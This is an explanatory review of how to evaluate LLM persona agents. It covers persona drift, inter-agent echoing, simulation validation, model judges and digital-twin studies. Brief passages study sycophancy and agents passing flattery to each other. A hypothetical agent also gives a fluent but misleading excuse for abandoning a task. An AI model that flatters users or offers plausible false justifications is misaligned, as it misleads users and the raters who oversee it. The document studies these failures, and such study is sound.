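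The size of the effect is much less certain than its pattern. Across all 57 sessions, the main judge found an average gap of only 0.165, and five judges from different model families disagreed about whether the average was positive or negative. They agreed more about which models drifted more. In an extension from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20, Fable 5.1 had a smaller one and GPT-6 had almost none, so not all newer models resist drift. The models continued to identify themselves as AI assistants, but their tone and willingness to state preferences changed.

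Lu and colleagues measured internal activity while the model was helping with code and found little drift. Ding and colleagues found drift when they measured answers to personal questions after the coding had stopped. An agent can therefore seem stable at its task and still give different answers when somebody changes the subject.

### Imitation of the conversation partner

Simulated agents often talk to each other instead of to people. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, studied echoing, in which an agent takes on its partner's role, such as when a client who came for advice starts giving it. Human annotators found echoing in 9 to 82% of conversations, depending on which models played the client and the adviser.

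One likely cause is how the software labels the conversation. Chat models need a label on every message, usually "user" or "assistant". If two agents read one transcript with the same labels, at least one of them may see its partner's words labelled as its own. Luo and Laban stored who had said each line and relabelled the transcript for each agent as "self" and "partner". The annotators then found no echoing. Drift in the agents' answers about themselves also fell, but less sharply and not reliably for every model and question. Confusing labels therefore seem to explain swapped roles better than a fading character.

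Agents also pick up each other's manner. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. When a model debated a copy of itself, its final replies settled into a characteristic region of meaning and style, whatever the topic. They call such a region an attractor.

The researchers then paired different models and measured how far each one moved towards its partner's region. A score of 0 means that a model ended where it does when talking to a copy of itself, and 1 means that it moved the full distance towards where its partner ends when talking to its own copy. GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.665 and Claude Haiku 0.266. Haiku often comments on the conversation itself, and its partners began to do so too. Other models spread flattery to their partners. The models also moved in directions that led towards neither region,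 so the result was not simply an average of the two styles.

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Maintain a Persona in Discourse?*, likewise found that how well agents kept their assigned personality traits depended on the setting and on which models were talking to each other. Joan's drift score therefore depends partly on whoever she is talking to, and changing the model that plays her neighbour could change how long she stays blunt.

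### A trained tendency to please

Developers train models on judgements of which replies people prefer, and this encourages sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users and flatter them. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) suggests that sycophancy may draw agents away from personas that depart from socially expected behaviour. Joan, who is short with people, would be at particular risk of this drift.

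Ko and Geiping's debates offer partial support. The Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move towards neutral positions whether they were instructed to support or oppose a proposal. But Grok stayed strongly supportive throughout, so softening is not inevitable.

Pleasing the user and returning to the default character are hard to tell apart, because the default assistant is itself agreeable. Under either explanation, Joan should become politer to an ordinary neighbour. With a neighbour who enjoys her rudeness, she should stay rude if the agent is trying to please, but become polite anyway if it is reverting to the default.

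### Measuring drift with side probes

A side probe is a question that an evaluator asks in a copy of the conversation, so that asking it does not affect the original. Luo and Laban use the following procedure:

1. Before the conversation starts, ask the agent a fixed set of questions about its identity and save the answers.
2. At chosen turns, copy the persona and the conversation so far into a separate call to the same model.
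3. Ask the same questions there, save the answers and discard the copy.
4. Convert the first and later answers into embeddings (lists of numbers like those used to score a memory's relevance) and calculate the distance between them.

drift at turn t = 1 − cosine similarity between the first answer and the answer at turn t

The result is 0 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and can in principle reach 2. Luo and Laban ask what the character's guiding principles are, how the character copes with stress, and what motivates the character at this stage of life. They set the model's randomness to zero for these questions, which reduces chance differences in wording.

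The table shows how this could work for Joan, using invented answers and similarities. The question is "What guides your decisions?"

| When | Joan's answer | Similarity | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | "Don't waste money, don't waste time, and keep the library open." | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Turn 10 | "I count pennies, I can't abide dawdlers, and that branch stays." | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Turn 20 | "Don't waste money, don't waste time, and let the library close." | 0.94 | 0.06 |
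| Turn 30 | "I try to listen to everyone and find a balance that works." | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The measure correctly gives the bland answer at turn 30 the highest score, but it scores turn 10, where Joan has only rephrased her answer, higher than turn 20, where she has abandoned the library. Luo and Laban's method relies on the assumption that rephrasing barely changes an embedding. An embedding can also barely change when a small change in wording reverses the meaning. An evaluator would catch the reversal by asking a narrower question, such as whether the library should close, and scoring the answer directly.

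Distance also does not show how an agent's answers are changing, or whether the agent had a good reason to change. Asking the model the same questions without a persona helps with the first problem. If Joan's answers are getting closer to that model's, she is reverting to the default.

Finally, probes measure only what an agent says about itself when asked. Leins and colleagues cite earlier findings that agents can keep giving steady answers to direct questions while the persona fades from their unprompted conversation. Joan might still describe herself as impatient in every probe while being patient with her neighbour. Evaluators therefore also need to score the conversation.

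### What the remedies achieve

The simplest remedy is to repeat the persona during the conversation. When Li and colleagues compared this with split-softmax, repetition worked better in later turns and split-softmax in earlier ones. Repetition also took up much of the context window.

Ding and colleagues inserted a single exchange of about 78 tokens (words or parts of words), which restored the assistant-like manner in nearly all the models. But the inserted text stated that the model had no aesthetic preferences, which nearly supplies the answers to some of the probes. In a separate test of whether models followed formatting rules, an exchange with the same structure but no persona content worked just as well, so part of the benefit may come from any fresh instruction.

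Developers who can access a model's activations can also use activation capping. Lu and colleagues set a minimum position on the Assistant Axis and moved the activations back to it whenever they fell lower. This cut harmful replies to role-play attacks by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of ability. However, it stabilises the default assistant, so using it on Joan would push her towards the character she already tends to fall back into.

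The September 2026 comparison by Leins and colleagues is the most direct test of when to intervene and what to say. They had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who tells a friend about the school day. They ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each. After every four turns, four model judges rated the latest segment on 18 symptoms, giving a total score between 0 and 54.

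Some agents received a two-sentence reminder to follow their persona, and others received the whole persona again. The software sent these either after turns 8, 16 and 24 or whenever the score had moved about 4.3 points from its first value. In another condition, a separate model was given the symptoms the agent was showing too much or too little, and it wrote a specific correction. For Joan, this might be an instruction to stop thanking her neighbour and end the conversation when she gets bored.

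| Intervention | First score → last score | Reduction in rate of decline after turn 8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 → 7.6 | – |
| Reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 → 10.9 | 22% |
| Reminder, when drift appeared | 26.6 → 10.6 | 27% |
| Whole persona, fixed schedule | 26.3 → 13.2 | 35% |
| Whole persona, when drift appeared | 26.2 → 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific correction, when drift appeared | 26.6 → 18.9 | 87% |

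Intervening only when drift appeared had no overall advantage over intervening on a fixed schedule. It also typically took more interventions, because agents given reminders or the whole persona crossed the drift threshold four or five times, while the schedule had three interventions. Repeating the whole persona worked somewhat better than a reminder. For students with moderate rather than severe symptoms, reminders had no statistically significant effect.

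The specific correction worked best by a wide margin, but the 87% covers only the decline after turn 8, and much of the drop in that condition had happened by then. The model that wrote the corrections also worked from the same 18 ratings that the researchers used to measure success, so the agent received advice on exactly what the judges would score. Leins and colleagues treat the result as exploratory because they did not test the correction's components separately.

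They also measured success by how close an agent's score stayed to its own first score, not by how closely the agent matched the behaviour of real students. A real student with ADHD might show fewer symptoms as a chat with a friend goes on, so an agent whose score stayed at 27 throughout could be less realistic than one whose score fell a little.

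## Designing the test: situations, controls and judges

An agent's score can stay steady for a whole conversation even if the agent doesn't behave like any real person, so an evaluator has to decide what a good result would show before running the test. The evaluator first writes down the claim, then chooses a standard of comparison, a sample of situations, the length and number of runs, the controls, and the judges. The order matters because each choice limits the later ones.

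### The claim and the standard of comparison

The claim is one sentence that the results are supposed to support. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims by how much evidence they need. An exploratory claim is that something might happen, for example that a town like Joan's could split over closing its library. A mechanism claim explains why, for example that the split deepens because neighbours talk mainly to people who agree with them. A policy claim predicts the effect of an intervention, for example that a public meeting would calm the dispute. Policy claims need the strongest evidence because a real council might act on them.

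The claim also determines the standard of comparison, so a claim about real residents needs data from real residents. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, propose a minimum standard with three parts:

- The check must concern the outcome or mechanism that the simulation is meant to inform.
- The evidence must come from human data or from experimental benchmarks registered in advance, and not only from an impression that the behaviour looks right.
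- The result must hold across several runs.

Researchers often fail to test the behaviour their conclusions depend on. If they build a simulated social network to study a feed algorithm, for example, they need to check whether the agents share posts and form ties as real users do. Showing that the agents write like real users does little to support conclusions about the algorithm.

### How researchers have validated their simulations

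Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies that tried to reproduce human social behaviour with interacting language-model agents. Twenty-two relied mainly on subjective checks, such as whether the behaviour seemed believable or resembled a familiar social pattern, and 15 of those used no other kind. About half of the 35 included some objective comparison with outside evidence, which the reviewers count as progress over older kinds of simulation. Most of the studies based their conclusions on a single run.

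One person classified all the studies. The search dates from March 2025, so the counts describe the field's early practice. The field has grown quickly since then, and a broader database search by Taillandier and colleagues in August 2026 returned 1,266 records.

Researchers simulated societies long before language models existed, using agents that followed explicit rules, such as "move house if too few neighbours are like you". Critics complained that these agents were too simple and that nobody could show whether the simulations matched reality. Larooij and Törnberg argue that language models help with the first complaint but may make the second worse:

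- A researcher can read and vary a rule, but cannot trace why a language model gave a particular answer. The same input can also produce different answers.
- Models may portray social groups as stereotypes, and they tend to write more politely and at greater length than people do.
- Models have read the social science literature. A pattern that seems to arise from the agents' interactions may be a published finding that the model has reproduced.
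- Models have no internal means of checking their answers and can behave erratically in unfamiliar situations. Researchers often want to simulate exactly such situations, because no human data exist for them.

Cost makes all of this harder to investigate. In Larooij and Törnberg's example, a run with 100 agents, each interacting ten times per step for 100 steps, takes 100,000 calls to the model. At June 2025 prices, that run cost about $5 with OpenAI's cheapest model and $100 with GPT-4.1. Testing every combination of ten values for each of two settings, with ten repetitions, takes 1,000 runs, or about $5,000 with the cheapest model and $100,000 with GPT-4.1.

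The reviewers still think these simulations are useful early in research, as a source of ideas to test by other means. For example, in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated the companies that build AI systems, along with the testers, customers, regulators and funders around them, to see what happens when testers keep their questions private. Language models made the organisations' strategic decisions, while fixed rules governed the market. Private questions narrowed the gap between test scores and customer satisfaction for most tests but widened it for a few. Dave and colleagues present this as a hypothesis for others to investigate, not as a prediction.

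Others defend exploratory use. *llms as behavioral study participants* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, argues that predicting human behaviour is valuable enough to justify developing a rigorous method, despite the risk of reading too much into noise. Taillandier and colleagues accept exploratory simulations if the overall pattern holds under new random seeds, paraphrased prompts and a change of model, and if evidence could disprove the resulting hypothesis.

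Ye and colleagues respond that researchers already use simulations to evaluate public-health measures and changes to online platforms, so a rule limiting simulations to generating hypotheses would not describe current practice. They also want exploratory results to pass modest checks. Calling a simulation exploratory is a sound defence as long as researchers claim only that something might happen, but it no longer applies once a council uses the simulated dispute to decide whether to hold a meeting.

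### Situations, length and number of runs

A test of realism needs ordinary situations in roughly the proportions in which they occur. For Joan, the evaluator could take them from library volunteers' diaries or a log of enquiries. The overall score is then a weighted average:

overall score = sum of (share of situations of each kind × score for that kind)

Suppose routine requests make up 80% of Joan's encounters and disputes make up 20%. If the agent behaves like her in 90% of the requests and 40% of the disputes, its score on a test with the same mix is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 = 80%. A test with equal numbers of each would give 65%. The evaluator should also report the score for disputes separately, because a rare situation may be the one that matters most to the user. The test should exclude situations covered in the interviews used to write the persona, or the agent could repeat an answer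 from its description.

The length of the test should match the intended use. A ten-turn conversation cannot show whether an agent keeps a promise due in the third week of use. If users will leave and come back, the test should also include separate sessions.

The number of runs determines how much of a result could be chance. Agents in the same town influence one another, so a single run with 500 agents does not provide 500 independent results. Ye and colleagues therefore ran each condition 30 times and counted each run as one observation. If Joan keeps her promise in 80% of 30 runs, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, compared with about 25 for ten runs.

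### What each control rules out

Suppose an agent playing Joan chooses the same action as a real librarian in 70% of situations. That figure means little without controls, and the table uses invented results to show how each control would change the way we interpret the 70% figure.

| Control | What the evaluator does | Invented result | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-persona baseline | Removes Joan's description | 60% match | The model's default behaviour accounts for most of the matches |
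| Demographics-only persona | Keeps only her age, sex, widowhood and former job | 68% match | Details particular to Joan add only 2 points |
| Reworded persona | Presents the same facts as a list | 55% match | The result depends on formatting |
| Repeated runs | Runs the original version again | 62 to 78% match | The 2-point gain could be chance |
| Human retest | Asks the librarian the same questions later | 80% match with herself | A score of 100% is not a sensible target |
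| Training-data check | Uses new, unpublished situations | 69% match | There is no sign that the model had memorised the answers |

Removing part of a persona can also show which of its lines drive a result. Michailidis and Santos (2026), in *The Challenge of Realistic Personas in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, built a social network of 500 agents with personas drawn from a US election survey. Each persona included the person's vote, party, and lists of people and groups they loved or hated. Half of each agent's feed favoured posts from the opposing party, yet the agents formed almost no ties across party lines. An earlier study had found that 20 to 33% of follows on the real Twitter crossed party lines.

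The researchers then removed the love and hate lists, the party and the vote, one after another, and ran each version ten times. Cross-party ties increased significantly once the lists and the party were gone, and further once the vote was gone. Deleting the same lines only from the agents' public profiles made little difference. Michailidis and Santos conclude that the model was treating facts about a person as instructions.

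The experiment used only GPT-4o mini and does not show which version of the personas is right. The survey respondents did hold these views. Deleting true facts until the totals match Twitter would only fit the simulation to one number, and the agents might still form ties for different reasons than people do.

Rewording a persona can affect the results even when it removes no information. Ye and colleagues had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect. Two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. Every persona described a strategic player trying to maximise its payoff, but the format varied between prose, a descriptive list and a table.

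GPT-5.2 agents with the list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than those with the prose. The gap was about 77 points with Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 with DeepSeek V3.2. An evaluator who had tried only DeepSeek would have concluded that the format had little effect. By contrast, changing how the software displayed the history of the game usually shifted cooperation by less than 10 points. Evaluators can't easily predict which details will matter.

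Ye and colleagues therefore call for robustness audits, in which researchers vary the design of a simulation and check whether their claim still holds. They first write down the claim, the changes they will make and what would count as the claim holding. They also separate changes that ought to affect the result from changes that ought not to. If Joan's neighbours meet only like-minded people, the dispute over the library may well deepen, as it might in a real town. A result that appears only under that condition is "scope-limited". Reformatting the personas should not affect the dispute, so a result that depends on their format is "implementation-sensitive". The other possible outcomes are that the claim is robust or that the audit is inconclusive.

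No laboratory can test every design choice with every model, so Ye and colleagues suggest concentrating on the choices most likely to affect the claim and reporting which ones remain untested. A robust result may still not describe people accurately. For example, the steadiness of DeepSeek's agents does not show that human players would cooperate at the same rate.

The training-data check matters most when a test reproduces a famous experiment or historical event. Larooij and Törnberg describe a simulation of historical wars in which the researchers restored the countries' real names to see whether the outcome changed. An evaluator can also use data collected after the model's training ended.

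Claims that interaction between agents caused a result need another control. Taillandier and colleagues propose replacing the agents with simple ones that never communicate but make each choice as often as the originals did. If a simulated town still reaches the same consensus, there is no evidence that the agents' conversations produced it.

### Human raters and model judges

Some results need no judge. For example, software can record whether Joan drove her neighbour to the clinic. But a person or a model has to judge whether she sounded like herself. Model judges are much cheaper, but they may miss things that people notice.

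Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) consider recognising who is speaking a precondition for judging role-play, and *PersonaEval* tests whether models can do it. They collected dialogue from English novels, Chinese screenplays and videos in which experts explain a subject at five levels. For the fiction, the model read a line from a known character and the reply to it, then chose who had replied from four candidates with similar descriptions. For the videos, it had to infer the audience's level.

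The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 68.8% of the time, and most models scored between 40 and 60%. Twenty university students averaged 90.8%. The models and the students answered different samples, so the gap between them is inexact. The researchers had removed items that were easy for another model, Qwen-max, which lowers the models' scores compared with ordinary dialogue. The students' items were ones that DeepSeek-R1 had confidently got wrong. People were clearly much better at items that were hard for models, but the test does not show how large the gap would be in a typical conversation. Stronger models have since replaced the ones tested.

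In one of the errors, Harry Potter wonders why Ron doesn't understand him, and someone replies that he is becoming obsessed with Malfoy. The speaker is Ron, but Gemini gave him a 10% chance and gave Hermione 75% because the tone was measured and logical. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models rely on style where people consider what the speaker is trying to do. A judge that relies on style could give Joan high marks for short sentences while missing that she had abandoned the library.

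Training models on role-play did not help in the cases tested, and neither did taking a majority vote over repeated answers. Worked examples in the prompt helped somewhat. A newer scoring prompt in *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (2026) has the judge consider how the speaker approaches the task and treats the other person, as well as the speaker's language, before giving a score from 1 to 5.

Model judges agree well with people on narrow questions. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents' memory, a judge that could see the correct answer matched human labels for 92.67% of 300 responses. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), the question was whether a model's response broke a particular rule. The judge agreed with people 86.7% of the time, and people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. Some of this agreement would occur by luck, so researchers also calculate Cohen's kappa:

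κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.71 between the judge and human raters, compared with 0.76 among the human raters themselves, so the judge was nearly as reliable as another human rater.

Results for broader judgements vary more. In *From Facts to Insights* (2026), a study of role-playing agents, GPT-5.1's scores correlated with those of two human annotators at 0.82 and 0.84, while the annotators' scores correlated with each other at 0.88. In *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026), five doctoral students rated 54 conversations for consistency and collaborativeness, without knowing which ones people had written. Their rankings correlated with those of a model judge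 at only 0.546 and 0.586. That judge was o4-mini, an older model, which may explain part of the difference between the studies.

Giving the judge a reference reply can help. *RAVEL* (2026) compared model judges with 36 expert annotators of written texts and found that a high-quality reference text improved agreement more than any other part of the judge's instructions. For Joan, the reference could be what the real librarian said in the same situation, though the judge should treat it as a guide and not as the only acceptable reply.

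Model judges have their own biases. Zhou and colleagues cite evidence that they favour text from their own model family, so the judge and the agent should come from different families. Adding more judges does not fully solve the problem. In *From Facts to Insights*, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro gave almost identical scores, but two models can agree because both miss the same errors. *PersonaArena* (2026) had several model judges debate before scoring, which reduced the influence of individual biases, but the panel could still miss subtle departures from a persona.

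Human raters are not a perfect standard either. Larooij and Törnberg point out that untrained people are poor at telling AI-written text from human text, and that some paid online raters may use language models to do the work. They treat a model judge's agreement with such raters as a reason to be wary of the raters.

### Why fluent text raises ratings

People are more likely to believe text that is easy to read. Taillandier and colleagues use this finding from psychology to explain the Fluency Fallacy. Suppose Joan's agent says it skipped the clinic because it sensed that her neighbour wanted some independence. The explanation is thoughtful and easy to follow, so a rater may accept it without noticing that the neighbour was left on the pavement.

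Better writing can even raise ratings while making an agent less like the person it portrays. A real Joan, for example, would say "Open till five" and go back to her shelving. Larooij and Törnberg note that statistical comparisons often find agents' text to be longer, more polite and more articulate than human text, even though raters struggle to tell the two apart.

Taillandier and colleagues expect the problem to be worst when a subject is complex and feedback is slow, when conversations are long, and when nothing in the simulation limits what agents can claim. They propose measuring it by comparing plausibility ratings with an independent check of whether each decision was valid:

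fluency index = 1 − probability that a valid decision gets a higher rating than an invalid one

Suppose Joan makes five valid decisions and five invalid ones, which gives 25 possible pairs. If the valid decision gets the higher rating in 20 pairs, the index is 0.2. If it does so in only ten, the index is 0.6, which means the ratings are misleading, since guessing would give about 0.5. Taillandier and colleagues have not yet tested this proposed index, and a high score could also come from careless raters. Showing some raters the decisions without the agent's explanations would help to separate the effect of the explanations from careless rating.

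Evaluators' main safeguard is to score the record of actions with the agent's explanations removed. The simulation should also keep its own account of money, objects and locations, so that an agent cannot spend money it does not have just by saying that it has paid. The evaluator can also change one condition and check whether the agent's behaviour changes sensibly. If a clinic appointment moves from Wednesday to Thursday, the agent should turn up on Thursday, even if it can give convincing reasons for going on Wednesday.

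### A test plan for Joan

This plan assumes that Joan's agent is based on interviews with a real retired librarian who has agreed to take part.

| Decision | Plan |
|---|---|
| Claim | In ordinary library and neighbourhood encounters over three weeks, the agent chooses the librarian's action almost as often as she repeats her own choice. |
| Standard | The librarian reads each situation and chooses from a short list of actions, such as helping, refusing or ending the conversation. |
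| Situations | Take 60 from other volunteers' unpublished diaries, in proportion to how often each kind occurs. Exclude anything that came up in her interviews. |
| Length | Simulate three weeks in separate sessions. Include a promise made in the first week and due in the third. |
| Runs | Run each version 30 times on each of two models from different families. |
| Versions | Compare the full persona with no persona, demographics only, and the full persona rewritten as a list. This makes 240 runs in all. |
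| Human retest | Ask the librarian about the same 60 situations two weeks later. |
| Scoring actions | Have software compare the agent's recorded actions with her choices, ignoring its explanations. |
| Scoring manner | Have three people rate a sample of replies against recordings of the librarian, without knowing which version produced them. Use a model judge for the rest only if it agrees with the raters about as well as they agree with each other. |
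| Rule for success, fixed in advance | The full persona must come within 10 percentage points of the librarian's retest score. It must also beat the demographics-only version by more than the margin of error, in both its prose and list forms and on both models. |
| Report | Give the results for disputes and for the promise separately, and list the design choices that remain untested. |

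## Comparing an agent with the real person it represents

The plan for Joan compares the agent's choices with a real librarian's, and the librarian's choices with her own two weeks later. Researchers have made similar comparisons for more than a thousand people at a time, and their results seem to conflict. A team at Stanford reported in 2024 that agents built from interviews were 85% accurate, while a team at Columbia found digital twins only slightly more accurate than a model given no information about the person. The two teams calculated accuracy differently and asked different kinds of questions.

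### Interviews with 1,052 people

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, recruited 1,052 US adults, with quotas for age, gender, race, region, education and political party. Each participant talked for about two hours with an AI interviewer, which asked scripted questions about their life story, work, health, money and politics, and improvised follow-ups. Participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances. They also filled in a personality questionnaire, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview, which provided a benchmark for how consistently people repeat their own answers and choices.

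The 2024 version of the study used GPT-4o. The revised version, from 2026, uses Claude Opus 5.5 and builds five simulations of each participant, which differ only in the personal information in the prompt:

- demographics (age, gender, race, ideology and party);
- a short self-description that the participant wrote;
- the participant's answers to other survey questions;
- the interview transcript;
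- the transcript and the survey answers together.

To stop the agents from copying answers from their prompts, the researchers removed each target question from the survey answers the agent received. They also dropped 27 survey questions that the interviewer had asked in almost the same words, which left 150 for the main comparison. The agents had to choose from the listed answers, so the study does not show whether they would evade the same questions in conversation.

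### What a score of 72.8% means

The agents with both the interview and the survey answers matched 72.8% of participants' answers. Two weeks later, the participants themselves matched 79.5%. Dividing one by the other gives the agents' score relative to the retest:

ratio to retest = 72.8 ÷ 79.5 = 92%

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) point out in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* that the widely quoted 85% from 2024 was also a ratio of this kind, not the share of answers the agents got right. On the 150 questions in the revised study, the GPT-4o agents with interviews matched 65.6% of answers.

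The ratio makes weak methods look good. Giving every participant the sample's commonest answer matches 59.3% of answers, which is already 75% of the retest score, although it requires no information about the individual. A more informative calculation starts from that baseline:

distance covered = (72.8 − 59.3) ÷ (79.5 − 59.3) = 13.5 ÷ 20.2 = 67%

The table applies both calculations to each kind of agent.

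| Source of the answers | Answers matched | Ratio to retest | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Agent with self-description | 59.7% | 75% | 2% |
| Agent with demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Agent with survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Agent with interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Agent with interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
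| Participants two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The 72.8% is the figure to use for predicting how often the agent will be right. The 92% is that score relative to people's own consistency, and the 67% measures how much the agent gained from knowing about the person. By that last measure, demographic information gave the agent almost no benefit.

The retest is a sensible benchmark, but an agent can score higher than it. Suppose the real librarian would agree with a statement 90% of the time and disagree the other 10%. Two of her answers would match 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, while an agent that always agreed would match her 90% of the time. Agents can benefit from this because their answers are more consistent than people's. When Park and colleagues ran the agents with both sources twice for 200 participants, the agents repeated 95% of their survey answers, compared with 80% for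 the participants themselves. An agent that reached 100% of the retest score could therefore still be a worse source of information about a person than the person is.

The agents also had a small advantage because the survey answers they were given came from the same occasion as the answers they were predicting. When scored against participants' answers from two weeks later, the agents with both sources matched 70.7%, and the ranking of the methods stayed the same.

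The interviews helped partly because they contained fairly direct evidence of people's survey answers. In a check on 200 participants, a model judged that people had stated the answer to 10.5% of the survey questions in their interviews, and had stated or implied the answer to 41.4%. For example, one participant mentioned 17 years on disability benefits, which in effect answered a question about having a supervisor at work. Interview length mattered less. The interview agents still matched 67.1% of answers with a random 80% of the exchanges removed.

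Outside researchers cannot fully check these results because the interviews are private. After the original analysis but before the revision, Park and two co-authors founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people.

### Eight ways a simulated sample differs from the real one

Agents can predict most individuals correctly and still form an unrealistic population, for example if they all always give the majority's answer. Park and colleagues therefore measured eight distortions that earlier research had found in simulated samples.

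| Distortion | Measure | Demographics | Interview and survey | People | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased averages | Distance between agents' and people's average answers, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 50% |
| Compressed variation | Spread of agents' answers ÷ spread of people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 | 57% |
| Distorted distributions | Average number of steps along the scale that answers would have to move to match people's | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 49% |
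| Over-linked answers | Average strength of the correlation between two questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 60% |
| Collapse onto one dimension | Share of all variation that a single underlying factor explains | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 64% |
| Ideological sorting | Average strength of the correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 60% |
| Inflated experimental effects | Size of an effect among agents ÷ its size among people | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 | 46% |
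| Hyper-rationality | How much closer than people the agents come to the choice that earns the most | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 | −4% |

Richer personal data reduced the first seven distortions by about half but eliminated none of them. The three measures of how answers fit together show that the agents were too predictable. A real Joan might be liberal about libraries and conservative about policing, whereas agents more often hold all the opinions that go with one political label.

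The inflated effects could mislead anyone who uses agents to plan an experiment, because a larger effect takes fewer participants to detect. In the four experiments with a clear effect among people, 3 to 20 participants per group would be enough based on the interview agents' results, compared with 21 to 145 based on the human results. The ratio of 4.9 is uncertain because it is the median of only five experiments.

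Existing surveys can be a better source of population figures than any of these agents. The published results of the 2022 General Social Survey were closer to the participants' overall distribution of answers than the agents' answers were. However, the survey results were far worse at predicting individuals' answers, and such results exist only for questions somebody has already asked.

The researchers also fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' interviews, survey answers and responses to the target questions. It matched 75.2% of the survey answers and closed a median of 69% of the gaps, compared with 53.5% for the prompted agents. The same model matched only 62.2% of answers when fine-tuned on demographics alone, so most of the gain depended on the detailed personal data. This method requires hundreds of people to have already answered the target questions, which removes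 much of the reason to simulate them.

### Why the economic games remain unrealistic

Interviews and surveys did not help the agents predict how people would play the economic games. In the public goods game, four players receive $4 each and decide how much to put into a shared pot, which the experimenters double and divide equally. Players get back only 50 cents for each dollar they put in. In the trust game, one player decides how much of $3 to send to another. The experimenters triple that amount, and the second player decides how much to send back. The games also included the Prisoner's Dilemma and a choice about how to share $5.

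| Average behaviour | People | Model with no personal data | Agent with demographics | Agent with interview and survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share sent in the trust game | 68% | 50% | 54% | 52% |
| Share put into the public pot | 74% | 50% | 56% | 56% |
| Cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma | 64% | 100% | 98% | 70% |

In the trust and public goods games, the agents gave close to half the money, the model's default, whatever personal data they had. The data made a large difference only in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where it made the agents' average more accurate but didn't help predict which people would cooperate. Across all five games, the agents with the richest data had an average error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting the sample's average for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and the participants' retest error was 0.21.

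The interviews contained little information about how people would play. None of the 200 transcripts checked stated it directly, and the model found some basis for inferring it in only 5.5% of cases. Park and colleagues suggest that people's accounts of their values may not show how they act when money or reputation is at stake. Joan might sincerely describe herself as careful with money and still put all $4 into the pot. The researchers propose supplementing the interviews with records of what people do, such as their everyday computer use.

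The "hyper-rationality" measure captures only some of the agents' errors. It is based on how much closer the agents come than people do to the choice that would have earned a player the most. In the public goods game, that choice is to contribute nothing, so the agents' lower contributions count as excess rationality and account for most of the 0.043. In the trust game, sending everything would have earned the most, because the second players returned 47% of the tripled amount on average. The agents sent less than people did, which was less profitable, so the measure does not count this error. When the researchers counted errors in both directions, richer data reduced the gap by 42%, with almost all of the reduction in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

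### The Columbia mega-study

Peng and colleagues built their twins from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of more than 2,000 Americans' answers to over 500 questions. The questions, which took people nearly two and a half hours to answer, cover demographics, personality, reasoning ability, economic preferences and susceptibility to well-known biases. In an earlier test on held-out questions from the same dataset, the twins had scored 72%, which was 88% of the retest score. That test did not compare them with twins built only from demographics, and many of the questions came from well-known studies that may have been in the model's training data.

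For the new test, the team invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 registered outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article or attitudes to hiring algorithms. GPT-4.1 answered the same questions as each of the 1,784 people who took part. The team scored closeness instead of exact matches:

accuracy = 1 − (average distance between the twin's and the person's answers ÷ length of the scale)

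If Joan answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6 = 0.83. The team also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins', which is 1 when the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

| What the model knew | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
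| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| All the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Giving the model hundreds of a person's answers raised accuracy by only 0.014 over a model that knew nothing about the person. The 0.002 difference between the full twins and the demographic twins was not statistically significant. The correlation improved more clearly but stayed low. The 0.748 is not directly comparable to the similar-looking 72.8% in the Stanford study because the scoring differs. Random answers score 0.629 by the Columbia formula, but only 35% when an answer has to match exactly.

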